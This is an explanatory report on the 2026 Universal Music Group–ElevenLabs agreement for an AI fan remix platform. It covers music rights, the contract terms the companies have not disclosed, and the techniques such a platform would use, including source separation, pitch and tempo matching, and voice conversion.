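# The Universal Music Group–ElevenLabs agreement and its planned AI music platform for fans

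## The two companies and the rights in a recorded song

On 10 September 2026 Universal Music Group (UMG), the world's largest record company, and ElevenLabs, which builds AI models for voices and other audio, announced a multi-year agreement on licensing and product development. ElevenLabs plans to launch a platform on which fans can make remixes, mashups and new interpretations of songs by participating artists and songwriters, along with what the companies call "personalized vocal experiences". The platform was still in development and had no public name at the time of the joint announcement (Universal Music Group, 2026). ElevenLabs will offer it separately from the music products it already sells.

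### Universal Music Group

Two of UMG's businesses matter for a platform like this. Its labels, including Interscope, Motown and Def Jam, sign artists and earn money from their recordings. Its publishing arm earns money from songs on behalf of their writers. A third, much smaller business sells merchandise.

UMG took in €3.394 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including €2.559 billion from recorded music and €590 million from publishing, according to Schwarzkopp (2026) in *Universal Music wächst im dritten Quartal zweistellig*, a report for the German trade magazine MusikWoche. UMG leads the market in recorded music and is second to Sony in publishing. Its revenue grew 11.7% from a year earlier at constant exchange rates, but much of the rise came from its purchase of Downtown Music. The company put growth without acquisitions at 5.3%. Universal Music Group (2026) reported revenue of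 €12.507 billion in its annual results for 2025.

Paid streaming subscriptions made up €4.884 billion of the 2025 total, nearly two-fifths, and investors watch that figure closely. On 31 July 2026, UMG's shares fell by a quarter in a morning after growth in subscription revenue slowed from 7.9% to 6.7%, according to Reuters' *Universal Music shares shed quarter of value on streaming concerns*. This suggests that UMG has a clear motive to find things fans will pay for beyond a streaming subscription, although in the announcement Sir Lucian Grainge, UMG's chairman and chief executive, spoke of "new revenue opportunities for the creative community" and not of UMG's own growth.

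In the last quarter of 2025, UMG had already booked what it called a compensatory payment, part of a licensing agreement with an AI music platform that it did not name. The platform was most likely Udio, which generates songs from text. UMG had sued Udio for copyright infringement and settled in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025).

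### ElevenLabs

Mati Staniszewski, now chief executive, and Piotr Dąbkowski, now chief technology officer, founded ElevenLabs in 2022. Its first product turned text into realistic speech. The company later added transcription and conversational agents, which are AI systems that talk to a business's customers by phone or chat. It moved into music in August 2025 with the app now known as ElevenMusic, for which it had licences from some independent rights holders. It also sells other companies access to its music models through a programming interface, the Music API.

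Investors valued ElevenLabs at $3.3 billion in January 2025 and at $11 billion in February 2026, when it raised $500 million, according to Reuters' *ElevenLabs secures $11 billion valuation in latest funding round* (2026). Most coverage of the UMG deal repeated the February figure, which is out of date. On 30 September ElevenLabs (2026) announced a valuation of $22 billion, set when investors bought $300 million of shares from its employees. By late November the company was in early talks to raise money at $33 billion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*.

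ElevenLabs had annual recurring revenue of $700 million in November 2026, according to one unnamed person cited in the same report, up from the $600 million the company gave in September. Annual recurring revenue projects a year's income from current subscriptions and contracts, so it is not exactly comparable with the sales in UMG's accounts. Even so, UMG's income is roughly twenty times larger. The two companies' valuations are much closer. UMG's market value was €26.6 billion after the July fall, and ElevenLabs reached its $22 billion valuation two months later.

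Little of this is evidence that people want to make music with ElevenLabs' tools. ElevenLabs credited much of its growth to conversational agents, and 55% of its revenue comes from business customers of all kinds. It brings UMG skill with synthetic voices and some experience in music, a market it had entered about a year before the two companies announced their deal.

### Two copyrights in one track

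A recorded song contains two works, each with its own copyright. The composition is the melody, harmony and words, which exist whether or not anyone has recorded them. The sound recording, also called the master, is one particular recorded performance. A cover is a new recording of the same composition. A streaming service that plays either the original or the cover uses both the composition and that recording, and pays for both.

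Different people usually control the recording and the composition. An artist who signs to a label normally transfers the recordings to it or licenses them for a number of years, though some established artists keep ownership. Songwriters usually hand their share of a composition to a music publisher, which licenses it and collects the money. Collecting societies do part of this work, licensing public performance and similar uses for many writers at once.

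UMG handles rights in both recordings and compositions, but not always for the same song. According to Morningstar's investor profile, *Universal Music Group NV*, UMG's publishing arm represents some writers who record for other labels and some who do not record at all. Conversely, an artist on a UMG label can have a hit whose writers are all signed to Sony or a small independent publisher. UMG can then license the recording but not the composition.

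The two copyrights also differ in scope, and AI makes the difference important. In the United States, the right in a sound recording covers only the actual sounds on it. A band that re-records a hit, copying every note and inflection, does not infringe the original recording but still needs a licence for the composition. American law makes that licence easy to get for an ordinary cover. Once a song has been released, anyone may record it at a rate that a government board sets, and the publisher cannot refuse. But this automatic licence does not cover changes to the basic melody or fundamental character of the work, so a fan who rewrites the chorus needs the publisher's permission.

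By default, American law lets any co-owner of a jointly written song license the whole song non-exclusively, but that co-owner then owes the others their share of the proceeds. In Britain, every co-owner has to agree. Large music services tend to seek permission for every share anyway, because they operate in many countries and because agreements between writers and publishers often override the American rule.

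### The singer's voice

Neither copyright covers the sound of a singer's voice. In the standard example, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a commercial, and when she declined, it hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The agency had licensed the composition and had not copied any recording. In 1988 a federal appeals court agreed that copyright does not protect a voice, but it ruled for Midler because, under California law, deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product takes something that belongs to the singer.

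Lawyers usually call this interest the right of publicity, or control over the commercial use of one's identity, and its strength depends heavily on jurisdiction. Tennessee rewrote its statute in 2024 to protect voices explicitly, including simulated ones. Other American states protect less, and other countries rely on a mixture of privacy, personality and unfair-competition law. These varying laws also cover a singer's likeness, such as her face or recognisable image. Owning the recordings does not automatically confer rights to the singer's voice or likeness.

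ElevenLabs runs a marketplace where companies can ask to use the voices of well-known people who have agreed to be listed, including Michael Caine. It has also faced claims from people who say they never agreed to the use of their voices, as Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs’s $11B valuation is more than twice the size of Suno’s* reports. Two voice actors, Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, alleged that the company had cloned their voices to make default voices for its customers, and it settled with them in November 2025. In May 2026 a group of journalists and voice workers brought a class action in Illinois, which was still open when the UMG deal was announced. They accuse ElevenLabs of extracting voiceprints, the measurements that identify a speaker, without notice or consent, so their claim concerns biometric data rather than the copying of a song.

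### Training a model and releasing what it makes

A generative music model is a program that produces new audio based on patterns in existing audio. Its developers gather a very large number of recordings, usually with text describing each one, and convert the sound into a more compact series of numbers. In one common design, the program then tries to predict the next fraction of a second of music from what came before. In another, the developers add noise to a recording and the program tries to recover the clean version. After each attempt, the training software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's internal values, which may number in the billions.

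After enough repetitions, those values capture regularities such as how a bass line moves under a chord change, how a snare drum decays, or what tends to separate a chorus from a verse. When a user types a request, the model uses these regularities to build a new series of numbers, which a decoder turns into sound. The finished model can reproduce recognisable stretches of some training recordings, especially songs that occurred many times in the training data, even though it does not store the recordings as files. Many models also accept an existing track as a starting point, which a remix requires.

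Two acts may therefore need permission. First, the developer copies recordings, and the compositions in them, to train the model, months before any fan uses it. Permission for this copying is called a training licence, and AI companies and rights holders are still fighting in court over when the law requires one. Later, the service makes new audio at a user's request and offers it to that user or to the public. If the audio contains a protected melody, a piece of a recording or somebody's voice, the service needs an output licence.

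A developer can need a training licence without needing output licences, or the reverse. One developer might train on a label's catalogue with the label's consent, then offer only wholly new songs in voices that belong to no real person. A training licence could be enough for that. Another might train only on music it had commissioned, then sell a tool that speeds up and re-orchestrates current hits. It copied no hits in training, but it needs output licences for all the hits it uses because every file it delivers contains one. UMG's arrangement with Udio involves both training and output. Bloomberg describes technology trained on licensed music from UMG's artists and a subscription service where fans customise, stream and share songs.

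Voices fit awkwardly into this scheme. A singer who lets a developer train a model on her recordings has not necessarily agreed to let strangers use it to generate new lyrics sung in her voice.

### One song and one remix

In an invented example, Hanne Lind sings "Slow Tram Home". Joel Marsh and Petra Costa wrote the song and each own half of the composition. Lind is signed to Northgate, a label that belongs to UMG, and Northgate owns the recording. UMG's publishing arm controls Marsh's half of the composition. Costa's half is with Fennel Songs, an independent publisher with no connection to UMG.

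A fan asks an AI tool for a dance remix with a faster beat, new drums, an altered chorus melody and two extra lines in Lind's voice that she never recorded. The fan, or more realistically the service acting for the fan, would need permission from these people and companies:

- Northgate, because the remix reuses actual sounds from its recording.
- UMG's publishing arm, for Marsh's half of a composition that the fan is changing.
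- Fennel Songs, for Costa's half.
- Hanne Lind, for the two new lines. Her contract lets Northgate exploit the performances she gave; whether it also covers an artificial performance depends on its wording.
- Possibly Marsh and Costa in person. Publishing contracts often give writers a veto over changes to words or music, and many European countries let authors object to a distortion of their work whoever owns the copyright.

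Other requests would need different permissions. If the fan replaces Lind's vocal with their own singing and keeps the original backing, nobody needs Lind's consent for a synthetic voice, but Northgate and both publishers still have to agree. If the tool generates every instrument afresh and has a synthetic version of Lind's voice sing the whole song, the result contains no sound from Northgate's recording. Under American law the recording copyright may then not apply, so only the publishers and Lind would need to give permission, though Northgate would probably cite its exclusive contract with her. To train on "Slow Tram Home" as well, the tool's maker would need a training licence from Northgate and both publishers, wherever the law requires one.

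UMG can give permission on behalf of Northgate and Marsh's publisher, but not Fennel Songs. In a country with Britain's rule on co-owners, Fennel's refusal alone would stop the remix.

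## What the agreement says and what it leaves out

Outsiders cannot easily tell which of those permissions UMG has given ElevenLabs, because the two companies have published a short joint announcement and kept the contract private. The announcement broadly describes what they plan to build but includes almost none of the contract's terms.

### What the two companies have agreed to do

Under the multi-year agreement, Universal Music Group (UMG) will license music to ElevenLabs, and the companies will make products together. UMG called this combination the first of its kind, which is somewhat overstated. In October 2025 it had licensed Udio for a fan service and formed an alliance with Stability AI, a developer of image and audio generators, to build professional music tools. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG has struck a new YouTube deal that includes ‘guardrails’ around AI* reported that the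 two deals came within a day of each other. The ElevenLabs agreement may be new in covering both kinds of product with a single partner.

The fan platform comes first, and ElevenLabs will launch it, but neither company has explained who will run it after that. Staniszewski hinted at an answer when he described the partnership as combining ElevenLabs' models and products with UMG's "global community and rights management expertise". ElevenLabs would most likely operate the service and deal with its users, while UMG would supply permissions and bring in artists. In that case, ElevenLabs would need the output licences. It would also be the obvious company for a publisher outside the deal, like Fennel Songs in the example above, to sue if a remix used its song without permission.

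The companies will also jointly develop AI audio products for artists and songwriters. These are presumably professional tools, but the companies have not described any of them. They also have not said who would own the software or whether artists signed to other labels could buy it.

The agreement also includes "additional products and fan experiences" in the months and years to come. This could be a firm duty to build more products or just a plan to keep talking. The difference matters for the music licence, which might cover later products automatically or let UMG negotiate a new price for each one.

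ElevenLabs will offer the licensed fan platform separately from ElevenMusic and the Music API. UMG's hits therefore probably won't be available to someone who writes an original song in ElevenMusic, or to a games studio that buys music through the API. Developers use the API, so nothing in the announcement supports the conclusion in The Next Web's *ElevenLabs signs its first major-label deal* that ElevenLabs can now offer developers something its rivals cannot.

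The companies have promised separate products but have not promised separate AI models. The separation may therefore be limited, because two products can look entirely separate to customers and still run on the same model.

### Three principles

According to the announcement, the two companies share three principles for AI in music: developers should build it responsibly, it should treat human artistry with respect, and it should "enable" artists and songwriters to receive part of the value it creates. As written, these are beliefs about AI in music generally. The contract would have to turn them into verifiable duties to make them enforceable.

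A commitment to build responsibly could become a promise that ElevenLabs will train the platform's models only on licensed music, keep records of what it used and let UMG's auditors inspect those records. UMG would probably also want a rule about what happens to the models when the contract ends. The companies have come closest to such terms in public by saying that the platform will be "built on licensed music and artist participation".

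Respect for human artistry is harder to write into a contract. In practice it would probably mean letting artists refuse particular uses of their songs and voices. A singer might keep one painful song off the platform, forbid political lyrics in a synthetic version of her voice, or have an offensive remix taken down. The contract might also stop the platform from presenting AI performers as rivals to UMG's artists. That would fit Grainge's remarks on an investor call about six weeks before the deal, when he described AI as a new instrument "and not the next artist", according to a transcript from Stock Alarm (2026).

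The third principle needs a percentage and a definition of the income it applies to. It also needs a way for the money to reach artists and songwriters, since UMG is a party to the agreement and most of them are not. "Enable" is a weak word, because a company can enable people to share in value without guaranteeing them any. Staniszewski's own remarks were slightly stronger. He spoke of ensuring that artists and songwriters are "fairly compensated", but did not explain what would be fair.

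The contract may well contain terms like these. Large music licences usually have detailed rules on payment, auditing and termination, and the parties rarely publish them.

### The missing terms

The table lists seven basic terms that the companies have not disclosed, or have disclosed only in part.

| Term | What the companies have stated | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Nothing | Whether ElevenLabs pays in advance, by use, as a share of revenue or partly in its own stock |
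| Length | "Multi-year" | The end date, and what happens then to fans' remixes |
| Exclusivity | Nothing | Whether ElevenLabs may sign similar deals with Sony Music and Warner Music Group |
| Territories | Nothing | The countries in which fans will be able to use the platform |
| Artists | "Participating artists and songwriters" | Who they are and how many have agreed |
| Launch date | "Now in development" | Even the year |
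| Price | Nothing | Whether fans will pay a subscription, pay for each song or use a free version |

UMG has evidently not given ElevenLabs exclusive rights to fan remixing, since it also works with Udio and has a deal with Spotify for AI covers and remixes. In the announcement, Grainge described ElevenLabs as joining a "growing ecosystem of partners". It is unclear whether ElevenLabs has accepted any restriction on its side.

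The announcement doesn't list the countries the deal covers. Music Business Worldwide called the deal "global" in its headline, but the announcement uses that word in connection with the deal only where Staniszewski refers to UMG's community. A worldwide licence is plausible because UMG operates worldwide. The companies may still open the platform in one or two countries first, particularly as the rules on voices and jointly written songs vary so much between countries.

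The word "participating" is also ambiguous, because an artist can participate by saying yes, by not objecting, or because her label had the right to decide for her. The Next Web took it to mean artists who opt in, and Engadget's *Universal Music Group is collaborating with ElevenLabs* similarly wrote of artists "who want to participate". Both are probably right, but the companies did not use the phrase "opt in". Grainge had used it on the earlier investor call, when he described the Spotify deal as covering songs by artists "who have opted in".

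UMG disclosed more about a similar deal. When it settled with Udio, Bloomberg reported that the planned subscription service, trained on licensed music, would launch in 2026. UMG therefore does not always withhold such details. The ElevenLabs platform may have been at an earlier stage, with its price and launch date still undecided, or the companies may have decided both and preferred to announce them at launch.

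### Training on UMG's music

The companies have not disclosed whether ElevenLabs may train AI models on UMG's recordings and compositions. "Built on licensed music" could mean that ElevenLabs has this permission, but it could equally mean that fans will choose licensed songs for a model trained on other music to rework. In the second case, ElevenLabs would need only output licences from UMG.

Other deals explicitly allow AI training. UMG, Sony Music and Warner Music Group all authorised Klay Vision, a Los Angeles start-up, to train generative models on their music, according to *Klay Image Emerges From Relative Obscurity to Announce AI Music Deals*. ElevenLabs itself signed earlier agreements in August 2025 with Merlin, which negotiates licences for independent labels, and with the music publisher Kobalt. Both allow AI training, and Kobalt's clients have to opt in, as Dataconomy's *ElevenLabs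 launches AI music tool with commercial rights* (2025) reported.

The omission of training rights is weak evidence that UMG withheld them, since a company that had won them would usually want to advertise it. But UMG might prefer not to mention training to artists who dislike the idea, and the companies may have left the matter for a later contract. If UMG did grant training rights, it matters whether ElevenLabs uses the resulting model only for the fan platform, because a model trained on UMG's catalogue could improve the songs that ElevenMusic generates even if no UMG recordings appear in that app.

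### UMG's publishing arm

It is also unclear whether the licence covers compositions as well as recordings. Universal Music Group, which signed the agreement, is the parent of both the record labels and the publishing arm. The companies repeatedly mention songwriters, including among those who will participate and share in the value, so the publishing arm is probably involved in some way. A remix platform would be of little use without rights in compositions, so it would be odd for UMG to license only its recordings.

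The companies do not say that the deal includes publishing rights. The word "publishing" appears only in the standard description of UMG at the end of its press release, and the headline summary refers to "tracks from participating artists" without mentioning songwriters. UMG has been clearer about other deals. Its publishing company made an agreement with Klay alongside UMG's own, and Grainge told investors in October 2025 that a new YouTube licence covered both recorded music and publishing, according to Music Business Worldwide.

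Even with a licence from UMG's publishing arm, ElevenLabs would need permission from outside publishers such as Fennel Songs. The companies have not explained who will obtain it. Staniszewski's mention of UMG's rights management expertise may mean UMG will help identify those publishers.

### How commentators read the deal

Music Business Worldwide noted that the announcement came a day after Suno, a rival to ElevenLabs that generates songs from text, announced the release of models developed with Warner Music Group, another major label, and two smaller music companies. UMG is suing Suno.

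A day later, in the Semafor news article *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, Angelo (2026) offered two explanations for such licences: they turn AI music companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers, and they are a bet that letting fans play with the technology may demystify it. The first explanation fits Udio better than ElevenLabs. UMG sued Udio before licensing it, whereas the claims against ElevenLabs that Music Business Worldwide describes came from voice actors, journalists and other voice workers, not record companies, so ElevenLabs seems to have become a customer without a record company suing it first. The second explanation is still untested, since fans could not yet use the platform when the companies announced the deal.

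The Next Web was more sceptical, arguing that the announcement leaves out everything that determines whether the deal matters, including how many artists will agree and what they will earn. This is a fair judgement of the fan platform. If a few dozen artists take part, it will be a novelty for their most devoted fans, but if most of UMG's stars do, it could become a new way of selling popular music. Either outcome is consistent with the announcement. The deal matters somewhat more for ElevenLabs, which has gained a major label as a partner whatever happens to the platform.

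In the same article, The Next Web described the partnership as awkward because UMG spent part of 2023 getting an AI-generated imitation of two of its artists removed from streaming services, and is now licensing vocal work to a company best known for synthetic voices. The Next Web did not consider this hypocritical, reasoning that if imitation voices are going to exist, a label would rather license them, with the singer's consent and for payment.

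The Next Web called ElevenLabs the first AI audio company that UMG had licensed, but UMG had licensed Udio almost a year earlier. The article also wrongly suggested that a UMG licence settles the copyright question and leaves only the European Union's rules on disclosing synthetic voices, because UMG cannot settle copyright for songs that it controls only in part. The reminder about disclosure is still useful, since those rules apply to a service that imitates identifiable singers even if every singer has agreed.

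### What the companies have said since

ElevenLabs posted a nearly identical version of the Universal Music Group announcement on its own website. That version also lacks artists' names, a price and a launch date.

UMG had an obvious chance to say more on 29 October, when it published its third-quarter results and Grainge spoke to investors. Universal Music Group (2026) emphasized subscription growth, profit margins and the Downtown purchase in the opening highlights of the results. Grainge talked about AI at some length on the call, but his reported remarks were mostly about "AI slop", meaning cheap, mass-produced tracks. He said that about 10,000 AI tracks a day were reaching streaming platforms in early 2025 and that the figure was now above 90,000 (Schlinger, 2026). AI acts had as many as five of the top ten albums on some platforms' blues charts.

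Grainge told investors that he was not arguing against AI. He wanted licensed innovation, transparency and fair economic terms, and he wanted streaming services to stop paying for unethically made AI tracks on the same basis as music with real and lasting demand. The ElevenLabs platform would presumably count as the licensed innovation he wanted, but his remarks included none of the details missing from the September announcement.

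Grainge's most concrete statement was a forecast that UMG's AI partnerships will bring in meaningful revenue from 2027, reported in Digimuziek's *Universal-baas heeft de blues ‘AI-slop vervuilt de hitlijsten’* (2026), a Dutch blog post that credits the trade site Digital Music News. The forecast covers the partnerships as a group, with Udio and Klay given as examples of partners, so it doesn't set a launch date for ElevenLabs. Spotify has a more definite timetable for its rival tool, which it plans to launch in the first quarter of 2027, possibly at $4 to $5 a month, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). If both reports are right, ElevenLabs may have to persuade fans to pay for its platform when many of them can already remix songs inside Spotify.

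## How fans could remix, combine and re-voice songs

Neither company has disclosed how the fan platform will deliver its four announced features: remixes, mashups, new track interpretations and "personalized vocal experiences". But audio engineers have general methods for all four, and ElevenLabs already sells tools that do some of the same jobs, so it is fairly clear how such a platform would usually work.

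### What ElevenMusic already does

ElevenMusic is the best evidence of what ElevenLabs can build. It began as a source of background music for brands, agencies and studios, and ElevenLabs relaunched it for ordinary listeners in April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Opened a Music Store While Taylor Swift Lawyered Up*. Users can change the genre, tempo or style of a track in the app's catalogue by typing a prompt. More than 4,000 independent and emerging artists were making music on the app at the relaunch, according to ElevenLabs' *Introducing ElevenMusic*.

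According to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs adds section-by-section song editing to ElevenMusic*, ElevenLabs released a new model, Music v2, in May. It then added tools for transforming songs on 2 July, reusable singing voices on 22 July, and Composer, which edits a song one section at a time, on 25 August.

In late November, ElevenLabs still let users remix other artists' tracks only in ElevenMusic, not in ElevenCreative, its tools for businesses and professional creators, according to *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative* (White, 2026). White, who leads growth for ElevenMusic, also wrote that the two products "use the same underlying technology". ElevenLabs may well use that technology for the fan platform too.

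ElevenMusic has apparently not used UMG's music so far. The day after the companies announced their deal, ElevenLabs made a newer model, Music v2.5, the app's default. Mulliner (2026) noted in *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet* that the UMG agreement was separate from the model.

These are mostly the company's own descriptions, and they include no measurements of quality. The fan platform will also be harder to get right than ElevenMusic, because millions of listeners know famous songs well and will notice if software has damaged them, while few know how a track by an unknown artist should sound.

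### Remixes

To remix a song, a fan would probably select it, then describe the change they want or pick one from a menu. In the earlier example, a fan asked for a dance version of Hanne Lind's "Slow Tram Home" with a faster beat and new drums. The software has to keep Lind's singing and replace the drums.

Remixing a finished recording is difficult because it usually has only two channels, left and right, with all the instruments mixed together. A remixer needs stems, the separate layers of a recording, such as the vocals, drums or bass. UMG's labels probably hold the original studio tracks for many modern recordings and could supply them. For other songs, the platform would need source separation, in which software estimates the stems from the finished mix.

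Developers train a separator on songs for which they have both the mix and the true stems. In a common design, the software charts how much energy the mix has at each frequency and moment. A neural network estimates how much of the energy at each point belongs to the voice, the drums and so on. The software uses these estimates to filter the mix, then turns the results back into sound. Voices and guitars share many frequencies, so the estimates are never exact.

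Researchers usually score separators by signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), which compares the energy of the true stem with the energy of the error. The scale is logarithmic. At 10 decibels the error has a tenth of the stem's energy, and at 20 decibels a hundredth. Ding (2026), in *Beyond SDR*, ran four open separators on 50 songs with known stems. The median scores, in decibels, were:

| Separator | Year | Vocals | Drums | Bass | Everything else |
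|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spleeter | 2019 | 6.35 | 5.69 | 4.96 | 4.22 |
| HT-Demucs | 2022 | 8.63 | 10.06 | 9.78 | 6.51 |
| BS-Roformer | 2023 | 10.78 | 11.68 | 9.68 | 8.12 |
| SCNet-XL | 2024 | 10.87 | 11.63 | 10.87 | 8.00 |

For vocals, the two newest separators left an error with roughly 8% of the voice's energy, compared with 23% for Spleeter. The "everything else" stem, which holds guitars, keyboards and strings, is still the hardest to separate. Larger models and more training songs seem to help. *Diff-VS* (2026) lists a vocal score of 12.72 decibels for a large version of BS-Roformer trained on 500 extra songs, and 10.66 for a smaller version trained without them. UMG could supply far more than 500 songs for training.

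A separator can leave traces of other instruments in a stem (bleed), or it can damage the sound it should keep, producing watery or metallic noises (artefacts). In Ding's test, BS-Roformer removed more bleed from the drums than SCNet-XL but introduced more artefacts. The two separators' SDR scores for drums differed by only 0.05 decibels, but BS-Roformer distorted the attack, the sharp start of each hit, about twice as much.

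This matters for dance music because listeners judge a drum hit's timing partly by the shape of its attack. A smeared hit can seem early or late even when the software has left it in place. Ding measured the audio but did not test listeners, so how often people would notice is unknown.

*SAM Audio* (2025) and *Embedding-Based Intrusive Evaluation Metrics for Musical Source Separation Using MERT Representations* (2026) both report that SDR is a poor guide to how good a stem sounds. In *Towards Reliable Objective Evaluation Metrics for Generative Singing Voice Separation Models* (2025), 30 people, most of whom used their musical experience at work, rated separated singing. HT-Demucs was rated lowest. The top-rated system rebuilt the voice with a vocoder, a program that synthesises sound, and clearly beat a system that only filtered the mix. The drawback for a fan platform is that the cleaner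 voice is partly a plausible reconstruction of what Lind sang, not her actual recording.

The new drums and bass in a busy remix would cover many of these faults, but a version with only the voice would expose them. ElevenLabs offers its own separator, which splits songs into two, four or six stems, but the company's post about its new tools, *Eleven Music*, gives no scores for it.

Once Lind's vocal is isolated, the software can speed it up and build a new backing from a library of loops or with a generative model. Then it has to balance the mix. A vocal from a slow ballad usually still has the ballad's echo, which can sound wrong over a fast, dry beat.

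The fan also wanted a different chorus melody and two new lines, which separation can't supply because nobody has sung them. The software has to generate a replacement for one part of the recording and keep the rest. Engineers call this inpainting, a term they borrowed from painting restoration.

ElevenLabs' *Music inpainting* explains how Music API customers can change part of a song. They generate or upload a song, then write a plan of up to 30 chunks. Some chunks point to a slice of the stored song, which the system copies unchanged. Others contain lyrics and lists of styles to include or avoid, and the model generates new audio for them. In one of the company's examples, a customer keeps the first 50 seconds of a one-minute piece and regenerates the last ten with different lyrics.

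By default, the model keeps new audio consistent with the chunks on either side. This smooths the joins but limits how different the new part can be, so customers can loosen the setting. The shortest chunk is three seconds, or a bar and a half at 120 beats a minute, so a customer replacing a single word would also have to replace the words around it. Composer lets people make similar edits without writing code. Users can rewrite a verse, slow down a bridge or change the key of a chorus, then choose from several takes, according to ElevenLabs' *Composer*.

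If a fan regenerated the chorus of a well-known song, a synthetic voice would have to sing it. If that voice matched the verses, the original singer would seem to be singing something she never sang. An ordinary remixing feature could therefore imitate a singer's voice without a separate voice tool.

### Mashups

A mashup plays parts of two songs at once, most often the vocal of one over the backing of the other. The fan might only have to name the two songs. The software splits each song into its parts, matches the songs' tempo and key, and lines them up.

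Suppose a fan wants to put Lind's vocal from "Slow Tram Home" (song A), which is in A minor at 100 beats a minute, over the backing of song B, which is in B minor at 120 beats a minute. The vocal must run 120 ÷ 100 = 1.2 times as fast, so each beat shrinks from 0.6 seconds to 0.5, and a three-minute vocal lasts two and a half minutes.

It must also rise two semitones, from A minor to B minor. A semitone is the step between neighbouring piano keys, and each one multiplies a note's frequency by the twelfth root of two, about 1.059. Two semitones multiply it by about 1.122, so an A that Lind sings at 440 hertz must become a B at about 494 hertz.

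The software has to change tempo and pitch separately, because simply playing a recording faster also raises its pitch. Playing it 1.2 times as fast multiplies every frequency by 1.2, a rise of 12 × log₂(1.2), or about 3.16 semitones. Lind's A would be 528 hertz, slightly above a C, and her whole vocal would be more than a semitone too high for song B.

The software can change the tempo alone by cutting the sound into very short overlapping slices and moving them closer together, which shortens the vocal but keeps each note's pitch. It could shorten Lind's vocal this way and then use a similar process to raise it by two semitones. Alternatively, it could play the vocal 1.122 times as fast, which gives the right pitch and a tempo of about 112, and then increase the tempo alone by another 7% to reach the target. The second method needs less stretching, but it raises the resonances of Lind's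 mouth and throat, which can make her sound smaller or younger, though better software corrects for this.

Both changes are moderate. *Towards Practical Real-Time Low-Latency Music Source Separation* (2025) shifts the pitch of its training songs by up to two semitones and, as a separate operation, changes their length by up to 20%, to give its separator more varied examples. Lind's vocal needs changes of about that size. Much larger changes start to smear consonants and can make long notes warble.

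The platform could also move both songs to a tempo and key between the originals, at 110 beats a minute in B flat minor. Song A would speed up by 10% and rise one semitone, while song B would slow down by about 8% and fall one semitone. These changes are fairly small, but fans of both songs may notice them.

A mashup can fail even when the songs match in tempo and key. The software also has to find the first beat of each bar, and beat-detection programs sometimes misread 120 beats a minute as 60. If a band recorded without a metronome, the tempo drifts, so a single correction won't work for the whole song.

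The chords can clash too. Suppose Lind holds a C over an F major chord. Raised two semitones, this becomes a D over G major, which still fits. But if song B has an A major chord at that moment, her D will clash with its C sharp. A DJ would hear the clash and move the vocal by a few bars or choose another song. A platform could test pairs of songs in advance and recommend the ones that work.

Of the four features, mashups have the least precedent in ElevenLabs' own products. ElevenMusic has a feature called Mixes, but these are personal playlists of 33 tracks that the app refreshes every Sunday, according to ElevenLabs' *Introducing Mixes on ElevenMusic*.

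The Music API comes somewhat closer to a mashup. A customer can place slices of stored audio one after another and have the model generate a "glue" passage between them. The slices could probably come from different songs, since each slice has its own source setting, but the result would be a medley because the songs wouldn't play at the same time. To make mashups, ElevenLabs would have to supplement the stem separation it already sells with tempo and key matching, which other audio software has had for years.

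### New track interpretations

The companies haven't explained how a new interpretation differs from a remix. The term most naturally suggests something like a cover version in a different style. For example, a fan might ask for "Slow Tram Home" as a salsa.

The software could do this by conditioning a generative model on the original recording, so the new audio follows both the recording and the fan's text. In the Music API, a customer can condition new audio on up to 30 seconds of an existing song and set the strength of its influence to one of four levels. Conditioning the first chunk influences everything after it, so a short extract can shape a whole track.

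It is hard to choose what to carry over from the original song. The tune may disappear if the model follows the original too loosely, while following it too closely mostly reproduces the old arrangement with some added percussion. Changing the lyrics while staying close to the original can also blur the old words into the new ones.

ElevenLabs acknowledges a similar problem with its Audio Reference tool, released in July as References. The tool generates a new composition with the tempo, instrumentation, production style and mood of a track the user uploads. The salsa fan wants almost the opposite. ElevenLabs warns in its documentation, on a page also titled *Eleven Music*, that Audio Reference "is not a remixing or genre-transfer tool" and may be unreliable if someone uploads jazz and asks for rap.

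Three ElevenMusic tools are more suitable and come close to what an interpretation feature would need. According to Mulliner's *Introducing Tools on ElevenMusic*, Genreshift keeps the voice and melody of a finished track and rebuilds everything else in another genre, while Unplugged turns a track into an acoustic version with the same melody and lyrics. Voice to Song takes a rough recording of someone singing, corrects the pitch and timing, and adds a full arrangement.

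ElevenLabs has not explained how Genreshift works. It might separate the vocal and generate a new backing to fit it, or generate the whole track, including the voice, from the melody and words. For a UMG song, the method would affect which permissions ElevenLabs needs, because the first reuses the label's recording and the second imitates the singer.

Song length should not be an obstacle. One ElevenLabs documentation page lists a maximum of five minutes for a generated song and ElevenLabs' *Music* lists ten, but either is enough for most pop songs.

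For now, users can't upload a UMG hit to References. ElevenLabs checks each upload against recordings that other people own and rejects any match, according to Mulliner's *Introducing References*. This is ElevenLabs' rule and probably not a technical limit, since the model should be able to process a hit as easily as a user's own demo. On the fan platform, ElevenLabs could replace the ban with a list of songs that fans may use.

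### Personalized vocal experiences

This phrase could cover almost anything involving a voice. These are some plausible meanings:

| Possible meaning | What the fan supplies | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| The artist sings the fan's name | A name | Generates a word or two in the artist's voice |
| The artist sings the fan's lyrics | New words | Generates whole lines in the artist's voice |
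| A different artist sings the song | A choice of singer | Converts the original vocal into the other artist's voice |
| The song is in the fan's voice | Recordings of the fan | Converts the original vocal into the fan's voice |
| The fan sings a duet with the artist | A sung part | Corrects the fan's singing and mixes it in |
| The fan sings as the artist | A sung performance | Converts the fan's singing into the artist's voice |

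The duet doesn't need a synthetic voice. Adding a fan's name to a song doesn't need one either, if the artist is willing to spend an afternoon in a studio recording a few hundred common names. With a synthetic voice, the platform could offer any name, but it would have to pronounce names like Siobhán correctly from the spelling and fit both Max and Alexandria into the same gap in the melody.

Three of the other possibilities depend on voice conversion, which changes the voice in a recording while keeping the words, melody and timing. A typical system extracts the speech sounds, the pitch at each moment and the loudness from the original vocal. It removes as much as it can of what identifies the singer and substitutes a numerical description of the new voice, made from other recordings. A synthesiser then turns the combination back into sound.

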